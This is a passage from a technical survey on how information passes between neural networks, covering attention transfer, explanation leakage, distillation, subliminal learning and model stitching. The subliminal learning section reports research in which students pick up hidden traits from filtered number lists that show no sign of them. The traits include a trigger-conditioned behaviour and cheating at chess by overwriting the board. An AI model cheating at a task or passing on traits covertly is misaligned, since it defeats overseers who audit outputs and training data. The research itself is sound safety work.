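Consider two short reviews made of exactly the same words: "I expected a bad film and got a good one" and "I expected a good film and got a bad one". Suppose the receiver has learned to score "good" as +1, "bad" as −1 and every other word as 0. With equal weights, both reviews come out at 0. The donor can use word order, so it classifies the first as positive and the second as negative. Suppose it then puts 0.9 of the weight on whichever opinion word agrees with its verdict and 0.1 on the other:

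| Review | Donor's verdict | Weight on "good" | Weight on "bad" | Receiver's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected bad, got good | Positive | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.8 |
| Expected good, got bad | Negative | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 |

The receiver now gets both reviews right, but only because the donor had already classified them correctly. If the donor had misclassified the first review, it would have emphasised "bad" and the receiver would have repeated the mistake. The heat map would also hide "expected" and "got", which determine how the two opinion words should count. Weights of 0.25 on all four words would describe the evidence more faithfully, but the receiver's score would be 0 again, so in this example the less faithful weights do better on the test.

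In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found an extreme case of such a leak. They examined explanation methods that train two networks together. A selector sees the whole input and chooses a few parts of it, and a predictor classifies the input from those parts alone. With one of these methods, L2X, the predictor identified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel. The brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits, but the selector had classified the image itself and encoded the answer in the position of the pixel it chose. The researchers prove that, when the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, methods of this kind that penalise the number of selected features will select at most one.

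To detect the code, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator on images with randomly chosen pixels hidden. The positions of the visible pixels did not depend on the digit, so the evaluator had no code to learn. When they gave it the pixels that L2X had selected, its accuracy was 11.4%, close to chance. A new network trained on the selected pixels would not have exposed the problem, because it could have learned the code too. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* describes encoding explanations in general as ones that allow better predictions than seems possible from the values they show.

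Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the donor without the receiver, so training did not push the donor to develop a code for the receiver. But the receiver trained on the donor's attention weights and could have learned any code they happened to contain. Training the receiver with random attention weights and then testing it with the donor's would rule out arbitrary codes, such as a high weight on the first word of every positive text. It would not rule out the leak in the two short reviews, because the receiver would still learn what "good" and "bad" mean.

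In the published results for all four tasks, the receiver with the ordinary LSTM's weights scored within about 0.02 of the LSTM itself. That would happen if the receiver copied the LSTM's predictions, but it might also happen if the weights picked out the right words. The adversarial LSTM shows that attention weights do not always leak a model's predictions. Its predictions on IMDb were as accurate as the ordinary LSTM's, but its weights did not convey them to the receiver.

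A further check would be to count how often the receiver makes the same mistake on texts that the donor misclassified. Another would be to build control weights from the donor's prediction alone, by emphasising words that a sentiment dictionary marks as agreeing with it. If the receiver does equally well with these weights, it has gained nothing from the donor's attention beyond the prediction.

A leak would undermine the label "important words", but the finding that attention weights carry information another model can use would still stand. Wen and colleagues similarly say the 2019 result weakens the claim that attention is not explanation but does not show that attention is explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote in AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020) that they could not say with certainty what attention weights reveal about models in general, and they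 encouraged researchers to test each task separately.

### Attention transfer between vision transformers

A donor that has never seen the labels has no classifications to pass on to the receiver. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2024) used such a donor in its main experiment. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Only attention moves information between patches, and every other step processes each patch separately. The donor had trained on photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, by reconstructing hidden patches. The receiver had the same design but started from random parameters, and its task was to sort the photographs into 1,000 categories.

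Li and colleagues transferred the attention in two ways. In attention copy, the donor processes each image alongside the receiver, and the receiver uses the donor's attention weights in place of its own. The receiver needs the donor permanently, even after training. In attention distillation, the receiver (here the student) computes its own weights, and its training loss has an extra term:

L = L_task + λ L_dist

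L_task is the usual classification loss, and L_dist grows as the student's attention weights move away from the donor's. The student can deviate from the donor where that helps with the task.

| Training method | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| From scratch, no transfer | 83.0% |
| Attention copy | 85.1% |
| Attention distillation | 85.7% |
| Fine-tuning all of the donor's parameters | 85.7% |
| Attention copy from an untrained donor | 72.7% |
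| Attention distillation from an untrained donor | 76.3% |
| Attention copy, weights averaged over all images | 79.7% |

Distilling only the donor's attention worked as well as fine-tuning, which starts from everything the donor learned. Results with an untrained donor show that the transformer's design does not account for the gain. Averaged attention weights, a control similar to shuffling, made the receiver perform worse than no transfer, so the benefit came from matching the attention to the image. The gain did not come from extra images either, because the donor and receiver trained on the same photographs.

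Li and colleagues reached 85.1% accuracy by copying attention from a donor that had not seen any labels, and 85.6% when they first fine-tuned the donor on the labels. If the copied attention leaked the donor's verdict, the leak would account for at most that half-point. Most of the improvement over training from scratch was already present with the donor that had not been fine-tuned.

These attention patterns carry much more information than one weight per word. With 24 layers, 16 sets of weights per layer and 197 positions that each attend to all 197, the donor supplies about 15 million weights per image, so the receiver might have used them to rebuild the donor's activations. Li and colleagues checked this with a standard measure of similarity between activations and found the receivers no closer to the fine-tuned donor than a network trained from scratch. Averaging the predictions of the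 distilled student and the fine-tuned donor gave 86.3% accuracy, higher than either model alone, which suggests that the two made partly different mistakes.

The method worked less well when the donor had trained on different images. For identifying species in the 2017 iNaturalist photographs, distillation raised accuracy from 49.7% to 69.3%, but fine-tuning reached 75.9%. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, the distilled student scored 54.3% and the fine-tuned model 56.5%, although they were equally accurate on the standard test. The donor's other parameters evidently held something useful that wasn't transferred through its attention. The results also depended on the choice of donor. With one trained by a method called MoCo-v3, copying gave 82.5%, which was worse than training from scratch, and distillation gave 83.3%, which was hardly better.

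### Receivers of a different design

Li and colleagues used donors whose design closely matched the receiver's. In *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried 20 donors from 11 families of vision transformer, always with a standard receiver of the same size. Seven families improved the receiver, but four, including the widely used DINOv2 and CLIP, made it worse than training from scratch, by as much as 5.1 percentage points. For a representative subset of donors, the results split the same way when Qin and colleagues trained for five times as long and when they used other photographs.

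All four unsuccessful families have components that the standard receiver lacks. DINOv2, for example, uses LayerScale, which multiplies the output of each processing step by learned factors. CLIP has an extra normalisation step, and BEiTv2 has LayerScale and a term that adjusts attention for the distance between patches. Qin and colleagues added the missing components to the receiver with random starting values, so they contained no knowledge from the donor. The table shows the effect on attention distillation, as a change in accuracy compared with training the same receiver without transfer.

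| Donor | Standard receiver | Receiver with the donor's components |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | −1.5 points | +10.2 points |
| BEiTv2, base | −1.7 points | +10.2 points |

Without transfer, the components did not help, and adding LayerScale lowered the small receiver's accuracy from 63.1% to 60.1%. (These scores are lower than Li and colleagues' partly because Qin and colleagues used smaller models and trained them for only 20 passes through the data.) Transfer from BEiTv2 still lowered accuracy when the receiver had only one component, though by less than when it had neither, and it raised accuracy only when the receiver had both.

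The later result shows that DINOv2's attention contains something useful, although a researcher who had tried only the standard receiver might have concluded otherwise. The standard receiver failed partly because it did not fully reproduce the donor's attention. Its attention matched the donor's almost perfectly in the early layers but diverged sharply in the last three, whereas the modified receiver's attention matched throughout.

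The evidence that design is the cause is strong for receivers, because Qin and colleagues changed the components directly. For donors, it comes from comparisons between families that also differ in training data and method. Qin and colleagues note that a cleaner experiment would train pairs of donors that differ only in these components. They also limit their claim to receivers that use standard attention. Other researchers have transferred knowledge from transformers to models with linear attention, an approximation that needs less computation, and to Mamba, a design that does not use attention, but the conclusions about LayerScale and similar components may not apply to those models.

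Qin and colleagues also tested whether the more useful donors simply had better heat maps, measured by how accurately each donor's attention outlined the main object in a photograph. DINO, a successful donor, scored 79.9%, and the unsuccessful DINOv2 and CLIP scored 69.8% and 68.9%. But DeiT, which also transferred well, scored only 51.6%. Adding the missing components for BEiTv2 made its transfer helpful instead of harmful, but lowered the student's own outlining score from 68.2% to 51.6%.

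## Training a student on another model's signals

Any student in distillation works alone once training ends, as did the vision transformers that learned to reproduce a donor's attention. The teacher can't pass on its verdict about a new film review, so the student can benefit only from what training has stored in its own parameters. A signal can therefore help a receiver at test time even if the same receiver could not learn it as a student. For example, Wiegreffe and Pinter's word-by-word network benefited from an LSTM's attention weights but could never have learned to produce them.

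### Two kinds of loss

In the most common kind of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's output probabilities. For one input, the loss is

L_out = Σ_y p_T(y) log₂ [p_T(y) / p_S(y)]

where p_T(y) and p_S(y) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to answer y. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the teacher gives a review a 0.9 chance of being positive and the student gives it 0.6, the loss is 0.33 bits. For a language model, the possible answers are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next, and the loss is an average over positions in the text.

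Researchers call these probabilities soft labels. With hard labels, the student gets only the teacher's final answer or text the teacher wrote, so a single example doesn't show whether the teacher's probability was 0.51 or 0.99.

For intermediate activations, the usual loss is a squared distance:

L_act = ‖M**h**_S − **h**_T‖²

Here **h**_S and **h**_T are the student's and teacher's activations at chosen layers. Researchers train the matrix M together with the student, and it allows the two vectors to have different lengths. They usually add one of these terms to the ordinary task loss, as in attention distillation.

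A low activation-matching loss, L_act, doesn't show that the teacher's signal helped the student. The student can lower this loss by copying parts of the teacher's activation that have nothing to do with the task. It may also store the copy where its later layers don't use it. To test whether the signal helped, researchers need to compare the student with a second one trained on the same examples without the signal.

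### Explanations as teaching material

*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) used this kind of comparison to rank methods that highlight the words behind a classifier's prediction. These methods often disagree. When seven of them each picked the most important 10% of the words in film reviews, any two methods shared between 11% and 49% of their choices, compared with 10% for random picks.

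Pruthi and colleagues reasoned that a good explanation should help a student predict what the teacher will do next. They measure this by simulation accuracy, the share of new inputs on which student and teacher agree:

A(f_S, f_T) = E_x[1{f_S(x) = f_T(x)}]

The term in brackets is 1 when the two models give the same answer and 0 otherwise. The value of an explanation method is the simulation accuracy of a student trained with its explanations, minus that of a student trained without them. Simulation accuracy doesn't depend on the true labels, so a student loses a point for correctly classifying a review that the teacher gets wrong.

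The teacher was BERT, trained on the IMDb reviews to 93.5% accuracy. Its students trained on its predictions and the highlighted words, then classified new reviews without highlights. Some students had an extra loss term that pulled their attention towards the highlighted words. Others also learned to predict which words the method had highlighted. The table gives simulation accuracy for one student of each kind. LIME fits a simple linear model to the teacher's predictions on altered versions of a review, and integrated gradients adds up the teacher's sensitivity to each word along a path from a blank input to the full text.

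| Highlighted words | BERT student, attention term, 1,000 reviews | BERT student, attention term, 2,000 reviews | LSTM student, second task, 4,000 reviews | LSTM student, second task, 8,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 92.6% | 71.1% | 85.1% |
| Random | 90.6% | 92.4% | 75.8% | 86.4% |
| Code for the verdict | 82.8% | 88.3% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 92.6% | 77.1% | 87.1% |
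| Gradient size | 91.6% | 92.4% | 77.3% | 86.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 93.6% | 78.8% | 87.3% |
| Attention | 93.9% | 95.2% | 78.1% | 88.3% |

Attention helped every BERT student more than the other signals did. For the LSTM students, it helped about as much as integrated gradients and a related method, layer conductance. LIME and plain gradients helped least. The LSTM student in the table has no attention mechanism and still gained, which suggests that attention did not do well only because students were trained to match it with their own attention.

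The third row tests for the kind of leak that Jethani and colleagues found in L2X. Its highlights cover the first tenth of a positive review and the second tenth of a negative one, so a student that had them at test time could get every answer right. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that this kind of leak doesn't work in their test, and these highlights did mislead the BERT student badly. But the LSTM student with 4,000 reviews gained 6.3 points from them, 4.7 from random highlights and 7.0 from attention. Most of its improvement apparently came from having a second task, so random highlights are a fairer control than no highlights.

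A student could also agree with the teacher by being good at the task. If it classified every review correctly, it would match the teacher on about 93.5% of them. The BERT student trained on 2,000 reviews with attention highlights agreed with the teacher on 95.2%, so it must have reproduced some of the teacher's mistakes.

The gains shrink as training data grows, which Pimentel and Cotterell's framework would predict. Highlights marked by people raised a student's agreement with the human verdicts from 75.5% to 81.5% when it was trained on 600 reviews, but only from 81.1% to 84.0% when it was trained on 1,200. In a question-answering task, a model's explanations helped a student trained on 250 examples but made no difference to one trained on 16,000.

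The ranking may not apply to human readers. Pruthi and colleagues showed 30 crowdworkers 40 reviews with the teacher's predictions and highlighted words, then asked them to guess the teacher's predictions on 20 more. Those who had studied random highlights were right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for attention highlights and 68% for LIME highlights, but none of the differences were statistically significant.

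*Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) turned the test into a training method. It adjusts the explanations after each step according to how well the student then predicts the teacher, and leaves the teacher unchanged. Optimising a signal for its receiver could encourage a code that only the receiver can use, but this explainer has little scope to develop one because it learns only how much weight to give each of the teacher's attention heads. Students trained with the optimised explanations predicted their teachers better on text, images and ratings of translation quality. The explanations also came closer to what people would highlight.

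### A judge and a student can disagree

Training students takes a lot of resources, so many researchers now show an explanation to a capable language model and ask it to predict what the explained model will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared the two approaches. Three small language models answered 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about one Wikipedia passage. The judge, GPT-5-mini, then predicted a model's answer to the second question from its answer to the first, with or without an explanation. The table shows how many percentage points the explanation added to the share of predictions that were exactly correct.

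| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's step-by-step reasoning before it answers | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Model's explanation after it answers | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

Hong and Roth then trained pairs of smaller student models on the same models' outputs. In each pair, one student learned only from the model's answers, and the other also learned from its explanations. Neither got an explanation at test time. Only step-by-step reasoning gave consistent gains. For highlighted sentences and words, the judge's gains had a weak or negative correlation with the students' gains. Each correlation covers only three models and two overlapping measures, so its exact value means little. Still, a ranking based on the judge alone would have put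 highlighted sentences clearly second.

A judge needs to use an explanation only once, and it can sometimes copy the answer from it. In one of Hong and Roth's examples, the question asks for the founding date of the Office of Eastern Medicine, and the model's reasoning states that the passage has no information about that office. The judge first guessed a date, but after reading the reasoning it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. A student, by contrast, has to learn something from the reasoning that also applies to other passages.

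The judge's gains are also weaker evidence about the explained model than they seem. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points, but it improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Most of the useful information was about the passage and would have helped predict any competent model's answers.

### A preference in a list of numbers

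People can read highlighted words and written reasoning. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that students can also pick up a teacher's traits from text in which readers find no sign of them. The effect is known as subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe the standard experiment:

1. Researchers give a language model a standing instruction such as "You love cats." This is the teacher.
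2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. A filter removes any reference to the trait.
4. A fresh copy of the original model, the student, trains on 10,000 of the lists.
5. The student answers 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The student names cats more often than it did before training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have found this effect in several models, including GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B.

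Cloud and colleagues could not find the trait by examining the data, even with another language model as a judge. The trait also did not pass between different base models. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, give the example of a GPT-4.1 teacher and a Qwen student. Cloud and colleagues attribute the transfer to shared initialisation, meaning that teacher and student start from the same parameter values.

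A model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, illustrates the idea. The model's output is *a* + *b* on number prompts and *a* on questions about cats. The teacher and student both start with *a* and *b* at 0. Fine-tuning raises the teacher's *a* to 1, so its output on number prompts rises to 1. The student then trains to match that output. Each step changes *a* and *b* equally, and training ends with both at 0.5. The student's output on questions about cats is now 0.5, half the teacher's, although it never trained on those questions. If the student had used separate parameters for numbers and cats, it would have matched the teacher on number prompts, but its output on questions about cats would have stayed at 0.

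The same argument works in general. If fine-tuning moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ from the shared starting point, its outputs on an unrelated input change by about JΔ, where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. A student at the same starting point has the same J, so its first training step on those outputs, with a squared-error loss, is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The dot product of that step and the teacher's change is proportional to ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. The step therefore cannot point away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. A student with a different starting point has a different J, so this is no longer guaranteed.

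### Is shared initialisation necessary?

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, asked how a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from numbers the teacher writes. The numbers might reflect meaningful associations, such as a cat-loving teacher writing more nines because cats have nine lives, or accidental connections in the parameters. To test this, they added random noise to a model's parameters and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. Noise should weaken learned associations, but the transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. Hadley and Gultepe infer that the trait is transferred through accidental connections, and that the student can pick it up only if it shares them. This is good evidence about how transfer works between copies of one model, but only indirect evidence about different models,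 because teacher and student always started from identical parameters.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the starting point directly in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used small Pythia and OLMo models, some of which share their initial parameters while others share their training text or its order. Three released Pythia models that were supposed to have different initial parameters turned out to have the original ones, so Tang and colleagues trained new models for that comparison.

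Tang and colleagues fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal and trained students on numbers the teachers generated. They trained control students on numbers from the teacher's base model, which did not have the preference. For each pair of base models, they found the highest probability that any control student gave to the animal across all the training settings they tried. A run counts as an exceedance if its student gave the animal a higher probability than that maximum. The median in the table covers only exceedances and compares each student with its own control.

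| Teacher and student | Exceedances, share of runs | Median gain among them | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
| Pythia, same initialisation, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points | 85.7 points |
| Pythia, different initialisation and data order | 19% | 0.8 points | 61.1 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points | 50.2 points |
| OLMo, same initialisation, different training text | 37% | 2.1 points | 13.5 points |
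| OLMo, different initialisation and training text | 37% | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points | 18.9 points |

Transfer therefore does not require shared initialisation. Tang and colleagues counted 5,010 exceedances between Pythia models that differ in both respects. If the preference never transferred between such models, there would be only a one in twenty chance of more than 586. But the effect is usually tiny. Four runs in five did not beat the best control, and half of those that did gained less than a percentage point. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often followed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

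Shared initialisation helped in Pythia, but in OLMo it made no detectable difference once the training text differed. In both families, it mattered much more whether the teacher and student were the same model. Tang and colleagues also address the claim in Nief and colleagues' title by testing transfer without LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves a model's original parameters unchanged. In Pythia, the preference still transferred, though more weakly and only with one of the two optimisers they tried.

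### What the numbers carry

To test how much of a preference number frequencies alone could transfer, Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a teacher's lists. They then made synthetic lists by taking lists from the model without the preference and replacing every number with a random draw at those frequencies, so that order and context no longer mattered. For a dog preference in the original Pythia model, students gave "dog" a probability of 0.730 after training on the teacher's real lists, 0.459 after the synthetic lists and 0.011 after the control lists. The synthetic lists kept (0.459 − 0.011) / (0.730 − 0.011), or 62%, of the transfer. This share ranged from 40% to 92% across four animals and three Pythia models, but only from 5% to 36% in OLMo.

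The Pythia figures need correcting for list length. After fine-tuning, these teachers usually stopped after about one number, while the synthetic lists had about ten, so students trained on the synthetic lists got many more draws from the same distribution. With one number per list, the dog preference kept 29% of its transfer. The choice of numbers clearly matters, though, because transfer fell almost to the control level in five of six comparisons when Tang and colleagues reassigned the frequencies among numbers with the same digit count.

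In larger chat models, shuffling a teacher's numbers removed most of the effect, so the signal must depend more on order and context in those models. The signal also seems to be concentrated in a few tokens. *Towards understanding subliminal learning*, by Schrodi and colleagues, traced transfer to the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much a preference changed the likelihood of each token in a list. For an owl preference, the five most affected tokens accounted for 67% of the total change on average.

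Soft labels gave different results in another experiment by Tang and colleagues, in which the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A filter discarded any passage that named an animal. Every student in the main Pythia comparison still acquired some of the teacher's animal preference, and students that shared the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage. The filter checked only the text, so students could still learn from the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names. In a version of the experiment that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss. Almost none of the preference then passed from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million, but some still passed between copies of the same model. In that comparison, a person could have found most of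 what passed between the different models by looking at the probabilities.

### What the student ends up with

Students often acquire a slightly different trait from the one researchers gave the teacher. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, asked students which animal they love. The original model named cats in 8% of its answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 39% for students of a cat-hating teacher. The training numbers conveyed the topic but little of the attitude, although for other traits, such as the colour crimson, the students' answers did depend on whether the teacher loved or hated it. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tested students on 30 traits at a time and found that some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 678 of 900 cases. For example, a teacher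 that preferred emerald could increase students' preference for green more than for emerald. An experimenter who asked only about the intended trait would miss this.

Students can also acquire more complex behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on the teacher's number lists replied in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none with male names. In another experiment, the researchers steered a teacher to cheat at chess, for instance by overwriting the board. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers.

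The kind of label made a large difference in an attempt to transfer a new skill, predicting the outputs of a small random network. The student trained on word lists and answers to everyday instructions, with all digits removed. When it learned from the teacher's probabilities, its predictions explained 38% of the variance in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. When it learned only from the teacher's sampled words, its predictions explained none of the variance, although it had learned to answer in the right format.

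These results fit the definition of usable information, which depends on who is trying to use the signal. A copy of the teacher can learn from a list of numbers that is almost meaningless to a human reader or an unrelated model. Amjith and colleagues could still identify the trait of nearly every student from the changes in its parameters, and they cite work by Hu and colleagues that recovers a trait from the training data by searching over prompts. Both methods need access to the models, so checking the text alone is a poor safeguard when one model trains on another's output.

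Tests that train a student on a teacher's explanations have a related problem. If the student shares the teacher's base model, it could pick up the teacher's habits from the written explanations regardless of what they say. Pruthi and colleagues used students of several designs to rule out a cruder trick, in which the explanation lists the teacher's parameters. For written explanations, a suitable control would be text of the same length that the same teacher wrote about something else.

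## Joining two networks with a learned map

Stitching trains only a small map between two networks and leaves their own parameters fixed, whereas in distillation the student can change all its parameters to fit the teacher's signal. If the joined network works, the donor's activations must have contained something that the receiver's later layers could use. Experiments published in 2025 contradict the stronger conclusion, drawn by many researchers, that the two networks had learned similar information about their inputs.

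### How stitching works

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Take two trained networks and freeze their parameters.
2. Choose a layer in each. Keep the donor's layers up to that point and the receiver's layers after it.
3. Put an affine map between the two parts.
4. Train the map, and nothing else, to make the joined network give the correct labels.
5. Test the joined network on new data and compare its accuracy with the receiver's own.

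For an input x, the joined network computes

r(A**z**_D(x) + **b**)

where **z**_D(x) is the donor's activation, r stands for the receiver's later layers, and the matrix A and vector **b** are the map. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, call the rise in error the stitching penalty. If the receiver alone is right on 95% of images and the joined network on 93%, the penalty is two percentage points.

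Most stitching studies use image classifiers, and many of these are convolutional networks, which hold a vector of numbers for each point on a grid over the image. The map applies the same matrix at every point, so it cannot move information across the image. With 64 numbers per point in both networks, the map has 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160 parameters, compared with about 11 million in ResNet-18, a convolutional network common in these studies.

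Bansal and colleagues found that training the whole joined network, instead of only the map, could fail to distinguish a trained donor from one with random parameters. They also considered linear probes, which work poorly on early layers because the classes there are not yet linearly separable. In stitching, the receiver's later layers can process the early layers' output further.

### From compatible to similar

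Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* to test whether two networks with entirely different parameters might still capture the same visual information. Their receiver was AlexNet, an early convolutional network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories with an error of 43%. The donors had a similar design and were trained on ImageNet, photographs of places, or a mixture of the two. The table gives the error of the joined networks, which Lenc and Vedaldi called "Franken-CNNs".

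| Donor's layers kept | ImageNet donor | Places donor | Mixed donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| First two | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| First three | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| First four | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| First five | 50% | 65% | 52% |

Without a learned map, the error was above 99%. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first two layers are generic and interchangeable, while the fifth depends more on the task. Even the worst combination in the table was far better than chance.

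Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test whether successful networks all learn roughly the same representations or each learn their own incompatible ones. Their results favoured the first possibility, which they call the "Anna Karenina" scenario after the novel's opening line that happy families are all alike. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, networks that differed only in their random starting parameters had penalties of at most 3 points. Donors that had learned their features without labels had penalties of at most 5 points.

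A better donor could also improve the receiver. A receiver trained on 10,000 images became more accurate when it used early layers from a network trained on 25,000. As a control, Bansal and colleagues used an untrained donor, and accuracy fell sharply, especially at later layers. They took this as evidence that the map was aligning activations rather than learning the task.

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined late layers of small donor networks to much earlier layers of the receiver and still got high accuracy, even though the receiver was then processing an image that the donor had nearly finished processing. They suspected that the map was producing activations that differed from the receiver's usual ones but led to similar answers.

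### Colour patches in a digit classifier

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested the inference on networks whose cues they controlled. They started with images in which each handwritten digit had its own background colour. The receiver had trained on digits with random background colours, so it had to use shape. One donor had trained only on patches of plain colour. When the two networks were joined before the receiver's first main block, they reached 99.9% accuracy on the matched colours and digits, compared with 97.8% for the receiver alone.

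The colour donor might have passed on digit shapes, because a layer can transmit a pattern that it never learned to use. Smith and colleagues therefore trained and tested the map on colour patches without digits. They joined the donor to a new receiver, which classified greyscale digits with 99.0% accuracy, and assigned each colour to one of the receiver's ten outputs. The joined network classified the colours with 100% accuracy wherever they made the join. This is at least as accurate as the receiver was on digits, but the scores come from different images, so they don't show that the joined network was better at recognising digits.

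They then replaced the donor with random numbers. For each class, they drew a random vector and made thousands of noisy copies of it, with the same dimensions as the receiver's input activations. This also worked, in both the digit classifier and a classifier for all 1,000 ImageNet categories. Further experiments joined networks trained on different kinds of images, including a receiver that identified ten bird species from spectrograms (pictures of sound). Stylized ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with altered textures, which forces a network to rely more on shape. The table gives accuracy on the donor's data.

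| Donor | Receiver | Joined before first block | Joined before third block | Joined before final classifier | Comparison score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random clusters | ImageNet | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet, ten categories | Birdsong | 15.4% | 25.0% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet | Stylized ImageNet | 58.4% | 61.5% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized ImageNet | ImageNet | 10.6% | 17.6% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

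The comparison score is the receiver's accuracy on its own task, except in the third row, which uses its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Each result comes from a single run, and Smith and colleagues treat these results as supporting evidence for the controlled experiments with digits. The last row shows that some joins fail. The Stylized ImageNet donor was only about 56% accurate even on its own images, so its activations probably did not separate the classes well.

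In another experiment, Smith and colleagues joined a digit classifier to itself but moved every label up by one, so that the correct answer for an image of a 7 was "8". The map could still produce the correct answers, especially at later layers. A network that distinguishes 7s from 8s must represent them differently, yet its representations of the two counted as compatible under the stitching test.

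### Why clusters are enough

An affine map can send ten points to any ten targets if the points are in general position, which requires at least nine dimensions. ResNet-18's activations have 512 dimensions just before the final classifier, so if the donor's activations form ten tight clusters, an affine map can move each cluster to a region that the receiver assigns to a particular label. This holds whether the clusters come from digits, colours or random numbers.

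Smith and colleagues tested this by spreading out the random clusters. At one join in the digit classifier, accuracy was 99.7% with a noise setting of 0.5 and 96.0% with a setting of 1.0. The classifier's accuracy on real digits was 98%, so changing only the noise could make the random numbers look either more or less compatible than a real network.

Usable information explains these results. With ten equally common classes, the label has an entropy of log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. A joined network that gives the correct label a probability close to 1 has almost no loss, so the donor's activations supply nearly all 3.32 bits in a form that the receiver can use. The colour patches carry that much information about their label but none about the shape of a digit, because the images contain no digits. The calculation does not depend on which input pattern produced the label, so a perfect score cannot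 identify that pattern.

The old inference therefore holds if "similar information" means information about the label on the test data, but not if it means that both networks respond to the same patterns in the input. *KLAS* (2026), which uses stitching to trade accuracy against computation, makes the narrower claim that successful stitching implies the donor's activations contain "sufficient task-relevant information" for the receiver, even if their geometry differs.

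The untrained donor is a less reliable control than it seemed. In Smith and colleagues' colour-patch experiment, an untrained donor also reached 100% accuracy. This happens because random layers keep easy classes apart, though they gradually mix up harder ones. Linear probes on an untrained ResNet-18 classified colour patches perfectly at every layer tested, while their accuracy on greyscale digits fell from 97.9% at the first layer to 82.9% at the last. Smith and colleagues describe the map and receiver together as a "complex but fixed probe". A high penalty for an untrained donor therefore shows that training helped to separate the classes, but it doesn't show which cue the trained donor uses.

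They also question whether a gain in accuracy means that the donor's representation is better than the receiver's. On the coloured digits, the colour-patch donor raised the digit network's accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%, and the digit donor raised the colour-patch network's from 68.6% to 98.5%. If a gain did mean that, each representation would be better than the other. Joining the digit network to itself also raised its accuracy, from 97.8% to 99.5%, because the map was trained on images whose colour reveals the answer. A network joined to itself is therefore a fairer baseline than the receiver alone. Against that baseline, the colour-patch donor's gain falls from 2.1 points to 0.4.

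### The loss gap as usable information

Almudévar and Ortega give this interpretation an exact form. Let Z_D be the donor's activation, Z_R the receiver's own activation at the join, and Y the label. The receiver's later layers r are fixed. The family V contains r applied to Z_R, together with r applied to every allowed map of Z_D. Their theorem is

I_V(Z_R→Y|Z_D) = max(0, L_joined − L_own)

where L_joined is the lowest loss that any allowed map achieves and L_own is the receiver's normal loss. The left side is the usable information about the label that the receiver's own activation would add for a predictor that already has the donor's.

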